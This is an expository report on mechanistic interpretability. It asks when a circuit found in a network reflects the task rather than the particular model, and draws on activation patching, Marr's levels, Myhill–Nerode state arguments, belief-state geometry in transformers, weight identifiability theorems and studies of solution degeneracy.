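# What a circuit reveals when a task allows only one efficient solution

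## What can a circuit found in a network tell us, and about what?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the weights slightly to shrink the gap. The people who build the network choose the algorithm and the data, but they get no description of how the resulting network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply one by examining the network's internals. Their typical finding is a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one particular behaviour.

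When researchers find a circuit in a network, they may be learning mostly about the task, though it is natural to read the finding as a fact about the network. If every network that does the task well must contain the same circuit, then researchers who find it in one network learn how the task is done, but almost nothing that distinguishes that network from the others. Judging whether a finding is mostly about the task or the network requires some care about what "finding a circuit" involves.

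### How a trained network computes

Most large language models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard account of how these compute. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of part. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text: a head scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, then brings in information from the positions with high scores. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both kinds of part add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

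$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the output of the previous layer and $h'_\ell$ is that vector with the attention heads' contribution already in it. After the last layer the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the highest score marks its best guess at what comes next. The numbers that arise along the way are activations. Weights stay put once training ends; activations differ with every input.

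Each part of the network adds its output to a shared running total, so one can ask what a given part contributed and which later parts used it. A small example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. After A B C A B, the network should predict C. In an early layer, a "previous-token" head adds to each position a trace of the token before it, so C's position carries a trace of B. At the second B, an induction head in a later layer gives a high score to the position with that trace, which is C's, and makes C a more likely prediction. Barez and colleagues report that these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer network with only attention heads. Larger networks use a similar but messier mechanism.

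### How researchers find a circuit

The most thoroughly studied circuit in a real language model completes sentences such as "After Ann and Paul left the office, Paul handed the keys to" with "Ann". In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, to 26 attention heads. According to an online *Case Study* of that work, the heads detect the name that occurs twice, suppress it, and copy the other name to the output.

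The crudest way to find such heads is ablation: set a part's activations to zero, or to their average, and see whether the answer gets worse. Activation patching is finer and uses a pair of prompts. Here the second prompt could be the same sentence with "Ann handed the keys to", which flips the right answer to "Paul". The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the first while overwriting the activations of some set of parts $S$ with their values from the second run, written $\tilde h_S$. The effect of $S$ is

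$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the network, $x$ the first prompt, and $M$ a measure of success such as the score for "Ann" minus the score for "Paul". If $M$ falls from 4 to 1 when a single head receives the other prompt's activations, that head has an effect of 3. If $M$ does not move, the head probably has no place in the circuit. The swap also works in the other direction, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes it: run the altered prompt, copy in activations from the original, and see how much of the original answer comes back.

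Patching single connections instead of whole parts shows which head feeds which. Large networks have too many connections to test by hand, so researchers have automated the search. One program, ACDC, works backwards from the output and deletes every connection whose effect falls below a chosen threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit. Researchers then check whether the circuit is necessary and sufficient. It is necessary if the behaviour degrades without it, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything outside the circuit runs on activations from the altered prompt. Few small circuits pass both checks cleanly. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit usually explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

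These experiments all show that a part matters, but not what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with zebra finches. Briefly silencing a certain song region disrupts the bird's singing at once, yet the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden failure came from the shock to downstream areas, so it doesn't show that the region itself produces the song. Removing a head from a transformer is similarly hard to interpret, because later parts can partly compensate for the loss.

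### Marr's cash register

The usual terms for classifying what a finding like this tells us come from the neuroscientist David Marr (1982), who held that one has to understand any information-processing device at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level, we ask what a device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, nor does splitting them into two piles, and buying something and then returning it costs zero. Marr took these four rules to define addition, but other operations also satisfy them as algebraic rules (a zero, commutativity, associativity, inverses). For example, a register that charged the cube root of the sum of the cubed prices would satisfy all four, yet it would charge $1.26 for two one-dollar items.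 The rule about piles excludes this register only if we already assume that the payments for the two piles are added. The mistake doesn't undermine Marr's point, but it is easy to repeat with networks, where a short list of requirements can appear to have only one solution.

The algorithmic level covers how the device represents numbers and what steps it performs on them. Most cash registers add decimal digits from right to left, carrying as needed. They could also use binary digits, and there are often several procedures for the same representation. The representation affects which properties of a number are easy to see. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal but hard in binary, and the reverse is true for powers of two.

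The implementational level concerns the physical parts. A child with a pencil may carry digits exactly as the register does, but without transistors. In a neural network, the particular weights, neurons and heads correspond to the transistors.

Marr put the computational level first, and compared trying to understand perception from neurons alone to trying to understand flight from feathers. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, objects to this priority. Pillow argues that starting from a theory of the problem worked for simple cases, such as locating a sound with two ears, but led Marr's own theory of vision into dead ends. Neuroscientists who began with the data, meanwhile, found things that no analysis of the problem had predicted, such as grid cells. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*,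 answer a somewhat different objection, that some of the levels are superfluous. Their example is a brainstem circuit that integrates signals about the eye's velocity to produce signals about its position. The wiring shows how the circuit integrates, but not why integration is the right operation, which is that position is the integral of velocity.

The two arguments are compatible. Pillow's complaint is about where research should begin. Anyone who begins with the parts, as most interpretability researchers do, still has to say which level a conclusion applies to.

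### One sentence, three claims

"This network has a name-copying circuit" can be a claim at any of the levels. *Interpretive Validity* (2026), an online standard for judging interpretability results, illustrates this with L9H9, an attention head in the GPT-2 Small circuit that researchers call a "name-mover". It and its companion page, *Computational Mode*, set a separate standard of evidence for each reading.

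| Level | What "L9H9 is a name-mover" means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Implementational | This head's activations affect which name comes out | Ablation, plus a matching pattern in the head's weights |
| Algorithmic | This head performs the copying step of a stated procedure | Swaps between inputs that change the output as the procedure predicts |
| Computational | This head helps to solve the problem of who receives something | Good behaviour across many kinds of prompt, and a reason why this is a problem worth solving separately |

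Ablation, the most common experiment, supports only the top row of the table. Writers disagree about which level of analysis circuit research belongs to. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put circuits and activation patching at the implementation level. *Computational Mode* places most work on the name circuit at the algorithmic level and criticizes that work for using computational language. Both placements are defensible, because "the circuit" sometimes refers to 26 particular heads and sometimes to the procedure of detecting, suppressing and copying.

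The ambiguity matters when comparing networks. Two networks that perform the same task agree by definition at the computational level, at least in what they compute. They almost never agree at the implementational level, because training a network twice from different random starting points produces different weights. Neither point needs an experiment to settle it, but whether the two networks use the same representations and steps is a real question, and most of the dispute about shared circuits is about that.

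Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show that transformers can do the same task in several ways. Their toy task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 transformers for each. All 600 exceeded 96% accuracy. This does not show that training would ever arrive at more than one of these algorithms.

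Sun and Toneva's evidence from trained models concerns the name task. Earlier researchers had found one circuit for it in the small and medium versions of GPT-2 and a different one across the sizes of Pythia, another family of language models. Sun and Toneva scored how hard it is to tell two models' internal representations apart, where 1 means indistinguishable. The average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two. So the task alone does not determine the circuit. The agreement within each family is harder to interpret, because models in a family also share a design and a training recipe.

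*Interpretive Validity* reports that Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour in a single network, and that several algorithms fitted it. A circuit that a researcher finds may therefore not be the only one.

### Compared with which other networks?

A task is a set of inputs the network sees during training, together with the outputs counted as correct during training. A solver is any network that performs the task to a stated accuracy. The reference class is the set of networks we compare with the one under study, such as all solvers with the same architecture. A circuit is task-forced if every efficient solver in the reference class has it, and model-specific if only some solvers have it.

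The word "efficient" excludes solvers that, say, store every answer in a huge table, but it has to be defined relative to a limit on size or computing steps. Rumana, in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, notes that Marr's method for finding edges in an image is a good solution only given certain limits on computation, and that different limits favour different solutions. The reference class of models matters just as much. The name circuit is common to both GPT-2 models, but it becomes model-specific if Pythia is added to the class, even though nothing inside GPT-2 has changed.

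A simple measure, this report's own, puts a number on what a finding reveals about one network. If a fraction $p$ of the solvers in the reference class have the circuit, then finding it yields

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}\ \text{bits}$$

about which solver one holds. One bit halves the list of candidates. Take 1,000 solvers, each equally likely to be the one on the bench. If $p = 0.99$, the finding leaves 990 of them, a gain of about 0.0145 bits. If $p = 1/2$, it leaves 500 and yields 1 bit. If $p = 1/8$, it leaves 125 and yields 3 bits. A circuit that every solver has yields nothing at all. Failing to find a common circuit is another matter: at $p = 0.99$ its absence leaves only ten candidates, a gain of 6.6 bits, provided the search was good enough to have found the circuit had it been there.

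The measure has limits. It reflects how far a finding narrows down the possible networks, but not whether the finding is important. The exact values of a few weights would single out one network almost perfectly and explain nothing. The measure also depends on how the finding is described. Every network that solves an addition task "adds", perhaps some "add by carrying", and hardly any "carry by means of these twelve neurons". In practice, $p$ is also an estimate, and often a poor one, since few researchers examine more than a handful of networks.

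Finding a circuit can be informative when we know nothing about the network, but tell us almost nothing when we already know that the network can do the task. Suppose that one in 1,024 networks of some architecture, whatever their training, contains a given circuit, while 99% of the networks that solve a certain task do. Finding the circuit gives 10 bits of information to someone who knows nothing about the network, but only 0.0145 bits to someone who has already seen it do the task. If few networks that can't solve the task have the circuit, most of those 10 bits are only evidence that the network can do the task, which would have been easier to learn by testing its outputs.

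### Universality

The universality hypothesis concerns how close $p$ usually comes to 1. Under its strong form, separately trained networks develop the same circuits and the same features, which are internal representations of recognisable concepts. Under its weak form, the networks follow the same principles but differ in the details. Strong universality would put $p$ near 1 even for fairly detailed descriptions of a circuit, while weak universality would do so only for descriptions of the general method.

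*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) lists the universality of features and circuits among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability. If this assumption holds, researchers can apply what they learn from one model to the next, but most circuits will not show what is peculiar to a particular model. The evidence so far favours the weak form of the assumption. Barez and colleagues cite patterns that recur across models, tasks and scales, including in small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Support for the strong form comes mostly from measures of similarity between two networks' representations, and recent studies have found such results fragile.

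## When does a task fix what any solver must keep track of?

Separately trained networks usually differ in detail, but for some tasks one can prove that all solvers must keep some of the same information. A machine that reads its input from left to right must remember certain facts about what it has read, or it will eventually give a wrong answer. The cleanest result of this kind is the Myhill–Nerode theorem about sets of strings, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s.

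### Counting to three

Suppose a machine reads a string of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, to decide whether the number of 1s is divisible by 3. The string can end at any point, so the machine must always have the right answer ready. Its state is everything it carries over from one symbol to the next.

Suppose a machine must decide whether the number of 1s in a string is divisible by 3. If it is in the same state after reading 1 as after reading 11, it must behave identically from then on, because its state is its only record of what it has read. After one more 1, the strings are 11 and 111, and the machine gives the same answer to both. The right answers are "no" and "yes", so it gets one of them wrong. Its state after 1 or 11 must also differ from its starting state, because zero is divisible by 3 while one and two are not. A machine that is always right therefore needs at least three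 states. Three are also enough, since the machine can step through them in a circle, moving one place for every 1 and staying put for every 0.

A prefix is whatever the machine has read so far. Two prefixes are in the same class if no continuation makes their right answers differ. By a general theorem, a machine with finitely many states can do the task without error exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such machine has one state per class. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) explains that the smallest machine is therefore unique, apart from the names of its states. Some simple tasks, such as checking whether a string has as many 0s as 1s, have no finite machine. The prefixes 1, 11, 111 and so on all fall into different classes, since each needs a different number of 0s to balance it.

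Larger machines can do the job too. One that counts 1s in sixes has two states for each of the three classes. If $h(u)$ is the state after prefix $u$ and $c(u)$ is the class of $u$, every errorless machine satisfies

$$h(u) = h(v) \;\Rightarrow\; c(u) = c(v),$$

so anyone who could see the state could work out the class. The converse can fail, as it does for the machine that counts in sixes. A researcher who finds that an errorless left-to-right counter keeps the three remainders apart thus gains 0 bits about which counter it is. Finding that it counts in sixes would be news about that particular machine.

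### A recurrent network that merges its states

Recurrent neural networks most closely resemble the machine in the theorem. They read one symbol at a time and carry forward a single vector of fixed length. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 units on streaming parity, the task of saying whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The training set held every string of up to ten symbols, about 2,000 strings. The trained network was still correct on strings of 10,000 symbols.

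To see how, they recorded the network's vector after each training string and counted two vectors as one state if they were almost identical. At first the states formed a full tree, with a separate state for every string, which amounts to memorising the answers. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually every new symbol led back to an existing state, and from then on the network worked on strings of all lengths. A machine that makes no errors can merge two prefixes only if they belong to the same class, and all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future answer.

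However, the theorem does not require prefixes of the same class to merge, and here many did not. The final network had far more than the two states it needed. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the mergers to the training process. If two nearby vectors should produce the same outputs and one already does, the quickest way to reduce the error may be to move the other towards it. Their analysis predicts mergers only with enough data and small enough initial weights, and their experiments matched this prediction. Outside that range, the network still solved the task it was trained on, fitting the training strings perfectly, but those strings had at most ten symbols, and it did no better than chance on strings of 100.

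### Solvers that are nearly perfect

The theorem assumes that the solver is always correct, on strings of any length. If even a small amount of error is allowed, the requirement can disappear. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. Which moves are legal depends only on how full each column is. This gives about $10^{21}$ positions, and a perfect model of the legal moves must distinguish them all. A program that picks a column at random distinguishes none of them, but in more than 99% of positions no column is full, so any move it makes is legal.

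Vafa and colleagues found a less contrived case by training transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. A model trained on shortest routes almost never proposed an illegal turn. The researchers then took pairs of situations, each a current location plus a destination, and listed the shortest continuations that were legal in one but not the other. The model's outputs reflected only 20% of these differences, compared with nearly all of them for a model trained on random walks. This is probably because shortest routes seldom contain the turns that would expose a confusion between two places. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%, while the random-walk model stayed at 99%. If a task consists only of the inputs a network sees in training, the network has to learn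 only the distinctions it needs to handle those inputs.

### Beliefs about a hidden source

Language models predict uncertain text, where there is often no single right answer. The same argument applies to them with probabilities in place of answers. Suppose the text comes from a hidden Markov model, a source that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who knows how the source works but sees only the tokens can do no better than to keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state, and revise it by Bayes's rule. If the belief is a row vector $\eta$, the token $x$ changes it to

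$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where the entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. Dividing by the total, which is what multiplying by the column of ones $\mathbf{1}$ gives, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a source that endlessly repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 can be sure that the random bit is next. After 10, the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal odds. The chance of a 0 is therefore 50% after either prefix. But if a 0 does come, the token after it is certain: 010 must be followed by 0, and 100 by 1. A predictor that had merged 01 and 10 because they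 give the same odds for the next token would have to guess at this point, even though an optimal predictor would know the answer.

An optimal left-to-right predictor must therefore distinguish two prefixes whenever they imply different distributions over future tokens, even if the difference only appears much later. The hidden states matter less, because many different hidden Markov models can generate the same data, and the predictor can merge beliefs that differ only in ways no future token could reveal.

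### Looking for beliefs in transformers

When a source has three hidden states, each belief about the current state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. For the source Mess3, these points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict Mess3's tokens, then fitted a linear map from its 64-number final-layer vectors to the true beliefs. The mapped vectors reproduced the fractal, and the map also worked on the 80% of inputs left out of the fitting. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

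In Mess3, though, the next-token predictions have much the same geometry as the beliefs. A better test is a source that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations tracked distances between the true beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (0.31). The network had kept distinctions that were not yet needed to predict the next token. They were readable only from the vectors of all layers together.

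These sources had at most five hidden states and three kinds of token. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to real language. A language model wrote documents while being steered by a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring, and a student model trained on those documents. A linear map fitted on 4,000 documents recovered an optimal observer's beliefs from the student's activations on 1,000 others. But the map did nearly as well on a control model that had seen the eight states just as often, with an $R^2$ only about 0.08 lower. The paper attributes this gap to the student having learned how each state constrains the next. If so, most of the fit comes from the easier task of recognising the current state after enough text written under it.

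### Format and architecture

A solver can keep the required distinctions in many formats. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly, although no linear map recovers its beliefs. Solving the task therefore doesn't require linearly readable beliefs, so their presence in trained transformers is a finding about training.

The task also leaves open how many dimensions a network uses to represent its beliefs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers trained on the outputs of five independent sources run side by side. Each combination of outputs had its own token, so nothing in the data marked the separate sources. A network could represent one joint belief about all five, which varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, or five separate beliefs in two dimensions each,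 10 in total. Here both formats carry the same information. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained transformers' activations, whereas the joint format would have needed 135.

The researchers then replaced some tokens at random, which makes the separate beliefs lose useful information. The transformers still came to use about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but later used more dimensions when there was more. Training therefore favoured, for a while, a compact format over distinctions that an optimal predictor must keep. Recurrent networks showed the same tendency, though less clearly.

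Architecture constrains the format as well. Bayes's rule takes tokens in order, each revision building on the last, whereas attention adds up contributions from all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked inside one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, at the point between the attention heads and the MLP. There they found a different fractal, which matched

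$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left( \pi\, T^{|z_s}\, T^{\,d-s} - \pi \right)$$

over a middle range of settings for the source. Here $\pi$ is the belief before any token has arrived, and each term of the sum is the correction that the token $z_s$ at position $s$ would justify on its own. The matrix $T^{|z_s}$ brings in the evidence from that token, and $T^{\,d-s}$ ages it by the number of steps since. The formula leaves out how the tokens bear on one another. The MLP then bends the result into the true belief geometry.

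The formula also predicts how many heads the network needs. A token's influence should shrink by a factor of $1 - 3x$ per step, where $x$ is the source's chance of moving to each of the other two hidden states. At $x = 0.15$ the factor is 0.55, and the attention weights shrank at about that rate. If $x$ is above one third, the factor is negative, so a token's influence should change sign at each step. Attention weights cannot be negative, and Piotrowski and colleagues found that models with one head predicted worse in this range and that adding a second head fixed the problem. So narrowing the reference class, here to small transformers of one design, can let us predict much more than we could from the task alone.

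### What a transformer carries forward

The Myhill–Nerode argument applies to everything that a machine carries forward. In a recurrent network, that is one vector. In a transformer, later positions can read every earlier one through attention, so the "state" is the whole collection of readable activations, which grows with the input. A transformer can therefore meet the argument's requirement just by leaving each token readable, without computing anything.

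*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves with a small example that the vector at a single position need not be a belief state. The only sequences in the data are ACA and BCB. The second token is always C, so a perfect next-token predictor can have the same output vector after A as after B, even though the sequences end differently. At the second position, it can attend to the first token to predict the last. Likewise, in the counting task, the output vector at each position must separate multiples of 3 from other numbers, but it need not separate remainder 1 from remainder 2.

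Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that transformers have no inherent incentive to compress the past into one vector. They add a second training goal, in which a small auxiliary network predicts the vector at the next position from the current vector and the next token. They prove that a transformer which meets both goals perfectly has a belief state at every position, so changing the training goal can force a network to form a summary of the past that would otherwise be optional.

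Even then, solvers can compute the summary in different ways. A recurrent network updates its count, or its belief, once per symbol. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a construction in which a transformer combines belief updates in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and repeats this until one result is left. The number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A transformer could add remainders the same way, so a string of 1,000 symbols would take about ten rounds instead of 1,000 steps and give the same answer.

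## When does a task fix the mechanism as well?

Solvers that must keep the same information can still compute it by different steps and in different parts. But in one simple kind of network, the function from inputs to outputs determines nearly everything inside, including the individual weights. The mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved this in 1992 for networks that compute exactly the same function and have no unnecessary units. Much of the argument about whether a task determines the mechanism is about how closely real networks meet those two conditions.

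### One function, one set of weights

Sussmann's networks have a single hidden layer. Each of its $h$ units multiplies the input $x$ by a weight, adds a constant, and passes the result through tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the units:

$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i).$$

*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) lists four ways a unit can be redundant. Its outgoing weight $a_i$ may be zero, so it doesn't affect the network's output. Its incoming weight $b_i$ may be zero, so its value doesn't depend on the input. Another unit may have the same incoming weight $b_i$ and bias $c_i$, or the negatives of both, so one unit could replace the two.

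Sussmann showed that if two networks without redundant units compute the same function, they have the same number of units and differ only in the order of the units and in some signs. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, negating all three of a unit's numbers leaves its contribution unchanged. A function that needs ten units therefore has $10! \times 2^{10}$ settings of the weights, about 3.7 billion, but they all contain the same ten units, so understanding one of these networks is enough to understand the rest.

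The two functions only need to match on a small open region of inputs. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* that the values of such a function on any open region determine it everywhere. Similar theorems hold for deeper networks. Fefferman and Markel (1993) proved one in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, under some technical conditions on the weights, and Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) gave a more general answer for tanh networks in *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability*.

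However, a task rarely fixes the function a network computes. Suppose a network has to output a number with the same sign as its input. Then $\tanh(x)$, $\tanh(5x)$ and $\tanh(x) + \tanh(3x)$ all solve the task perfectly. None has a redundant unit, even though the first two use one unit and the third uses two.

Solvers are also only approximately accurate, and two networks can compute nearly the same function with very different weights. But Bioli and colleagues show that if a sequence of networks comes ever closer to the function of a non-redundant network of the same size, their weights stay bounded. Together with Sussmann's theorem, this means the weights must approach those of the target network, up to reordering and sign flips. The result doesn't establish how close the functions have to be before the weights are close.

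### What a spare unit allows

A single spare unit is enough to break the uniqueness. Take a unit with outgoing weight $w$, add a copy with the same $b$ and $c$, and divide the outgoing weight between them:

$$\alpha w \tanh(bx + c) + (1-\alpha)\, w \tanh(bx + c) = w \tanh(bx + c).$$

This holds for every number $\alpha$, so a continuum of networks computes one function.

The choice of $\alpha$ doesn't affect the network's outputs, but it changes what a researcher would find inside. At $\alpha = 1/2$, deleting the original unit halves the pair's contribution. At $\alpha = 1$ it removes the contribution, and at $\alpha = 0$ it does nothing. At $\alpha = 5$ it leaves only the copy, with a weight of $-4w$, so the contribution is reversed and four times as large. Depending on $\alpha$, an ablation experiment could therefore make the same unit look essential, irrelevant or harmful. When $\alpha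 = 1$, the copy's outgoing weight is zero, so its incoming weights can take any values, and a researcher might find a recognisable feature there that has no bearing on the task.

Farrugia-Roberts proves that if a network has a redundant unit, a continuous path connects any two networks of that size that compute its function, and the output stays the same at every point on the path. If at least half the units are redundant, the path needs at most seven straight segments.

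A random draw of the weights has zero probability of producing an exactly redundant network. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training may still favour such networks because they are simple. Nearly redundant networks have a nonzero probability even under a random draw, and their weights can vary almost as freely if a small error is acceptable.

### The contravariance principle

A hard enough task might meet both of Sussmann's conditions, because few functions would be acceptable and the network would need all its units. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) proposed a general principle of this kind, which they call the contravariance principle. It states that, for a given type of architecture, harder tasks have smaller and less dispersed sets of solutions. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A can also solve B. For example, many different networks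 can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs of natural scenes into 1,000 categories. Cao and Yamins expect those few to resemble one another in the ways that matter for the task.

Cao and Yamins take their main evidence from vision. Networks trained only to label photographs, without any brain data, predicted how neurons in several visual areas of a monkey's brain respond to new images. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers that didn't correspond to the brain area in question all predicted the responses less well. Cao and Yamins argue that the trained networks' success would be a miracle unless the task had pushed brains and networks towards similar solutions.

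Part of the principle is true by definition. If every solution to A also solves B, then A can't have more solutions than B. But A's solutions aren't necessarily more alike. Suppose an easy task has eleven solutions, located at the whole numbers from 0 to 10 on a line, and a harder task eliminates all of them except 0 and 10. There are now fewer solutions, but the average distance between two different solutions has risen from 4 to 10. Whether hard tasks tend to leave one cluster of solutions or several distant ones is an empirical question, and Cao and Yamins treat it as one. They also allow that several solutions may have been possible but history produced only one, in which case all the observed solvers would match even though the task didn't force them to.

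### From similar layers to matching units

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems by defining "hard" and "alike" mathematically. They consider two networks, A and B, and represent a layer by the vector $z$ of its units' values just before the nonlinearity. In the simplest case, the nonlinearity is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Two layers, A and B, are weakly aligned if a single affine map (multiplication by a matrix, plus a constant) turns A's vector into B's for every input in the task. They are strongly aligned if each unit in A can be paired with a different unit in B whose value is always a fixed multiple of the A unit's value. If A's units are $z_1$ and $z_2$ and B's are $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$, the layers are weakly but not strongly aligned. They hold the same information, but no unit in B is a fixed multiple of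 a unit in A.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that this kind of mismatch is impossible if the next layers are also weakly aligned. In the example, ReLU puts bends in A's signals where $z_1 = 0$ and where $z_2 = 0$, and in B's signals where $z_1 + z_2 = 0$ and where $z_1 - z_2 = 0$. Each network builds its next layer from these bent signals, and no affine map can shift or straighten a bend, so the next layers can't be weakly aligned. If the next layers of two networks are weakly aligned, the bends must coincide. Two linear functions that are zero in exactly the same places are multiples of each other, so the units are partners.

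The argument covers only the units whose bends make a difference. Yamins and Nayebi count a unit, or "axis", as used if the task's inputs carry it across zero and the next layer reads it. They measure the difficulty of a task by its used-axis budget $m$, the smallest number of used units with which any network of the given architecture can get its error below a chosen limit. If the layer has $d$ units in all, then

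$$\mathrm{AxisAlign} \ge \frac{m}{d},$$

where AxisAlign is the share of A's units that have a partner in B. With $d = 100$ and $m = 80$, the bound is 0.8, so at least 80 of the 100 units must have partners. The other 20 may or may not. If the task needs only 5 used units, the bound is 0.05, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

The bound rests on strong assumptions. Weak alignment must hold exactly for both pairs of adjacent layers, and no two of the counted units in a network may bend in the same place, which excludes the split unit. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version for approximate alignment, which subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the mismatch. They haven't calculated the constants in that penalty for any real architecture.

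Even so, the theorem starts from two networks that are already much alike. The "zippering" theorems assume less, starting from weak alignment at one late layer and deriving strong alignment at the layers before it. The proof works backwards, and its central step resembles Sussmann's theorem. If two layers without redundant units produce matching outputs, then their units must match too. This makes the layers weakly aligned, so the same argument applies one layer further back. The step can fail for certain exceptional settings of the weights, but these have zero volume among all settings.

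With approximate alignment, the guarantee can weaken quickly on the way back. Let $e_s$ be the mismatch at the late layer $s$, and let $K$ be the most by which the steps back to an earlier layer $r$ can multiply it. The share of units at layer $r$ that match with accuracy $\theta$ or better is then at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{d_r}\left(\frac{K e_s}{1-\theta}\right)^2,$$

where $d_r$ is the number of units in that layer. Take a layer of 100 units, ten steps back, with $\theta = 0.9$ and a mismatch that can double at each step. Then $K = 2^{10} = 1024$, and the bound comes to $1 - (1024\, e_s)^2$. To guarantee that even half the units match, the mismatch at the end would have to be below 0.0007.

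Doing the same task doesn't guarantee that two models meet the theorem's starting condition either. Two classifiers can both label every photograph correctly while giving the other labels unrelated scores. Next-token prediction comes closer to what the theorem needs, because all perfect predictors must output the same probabilities.

The remaining assumption is minimality. Yamins and Nayebi think $m/d$ is often moderate or high in practice, since large language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that they use the extra units. They present this as a working guess, to be checked by pruning networks or retraining narrower ones. The ratio also depends on the error limit, because a network may need nearly all its units to reach its best score but only a small part of them to reach a passable one.

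In transformers, Yamins and Nayebi find that the hidden units in the MLPs must match under similar conditions, as must the attention heads, with some allowance for internal symmetries. The individual coordinates of the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, need not match. Comparing two transformers coordinate by coordinate in the residual stream could therefore miss a close correspondence between their MLPs.

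### A test on 3,400 recurrent networks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the principle on 3,400 small tanh networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. The four tasks were remembering the latest signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, and tracking position from movements. In the basic set-up, they trained 50 networks per task, each with 128 units and its own random start. They stopped training at a fixed error threshold so that the networks would have similar skill.

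They measured disagreement between the networks, or degeneracy, at three levels. For dynamics, they compared how the networks' activity evolved over time, ignoring rotations. For weights, they took the distance between two networks' recurrent weight matrices after finding the best reordering of the units. For behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors varied when the trials, or the delays within them, were twice as long as in training.

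| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
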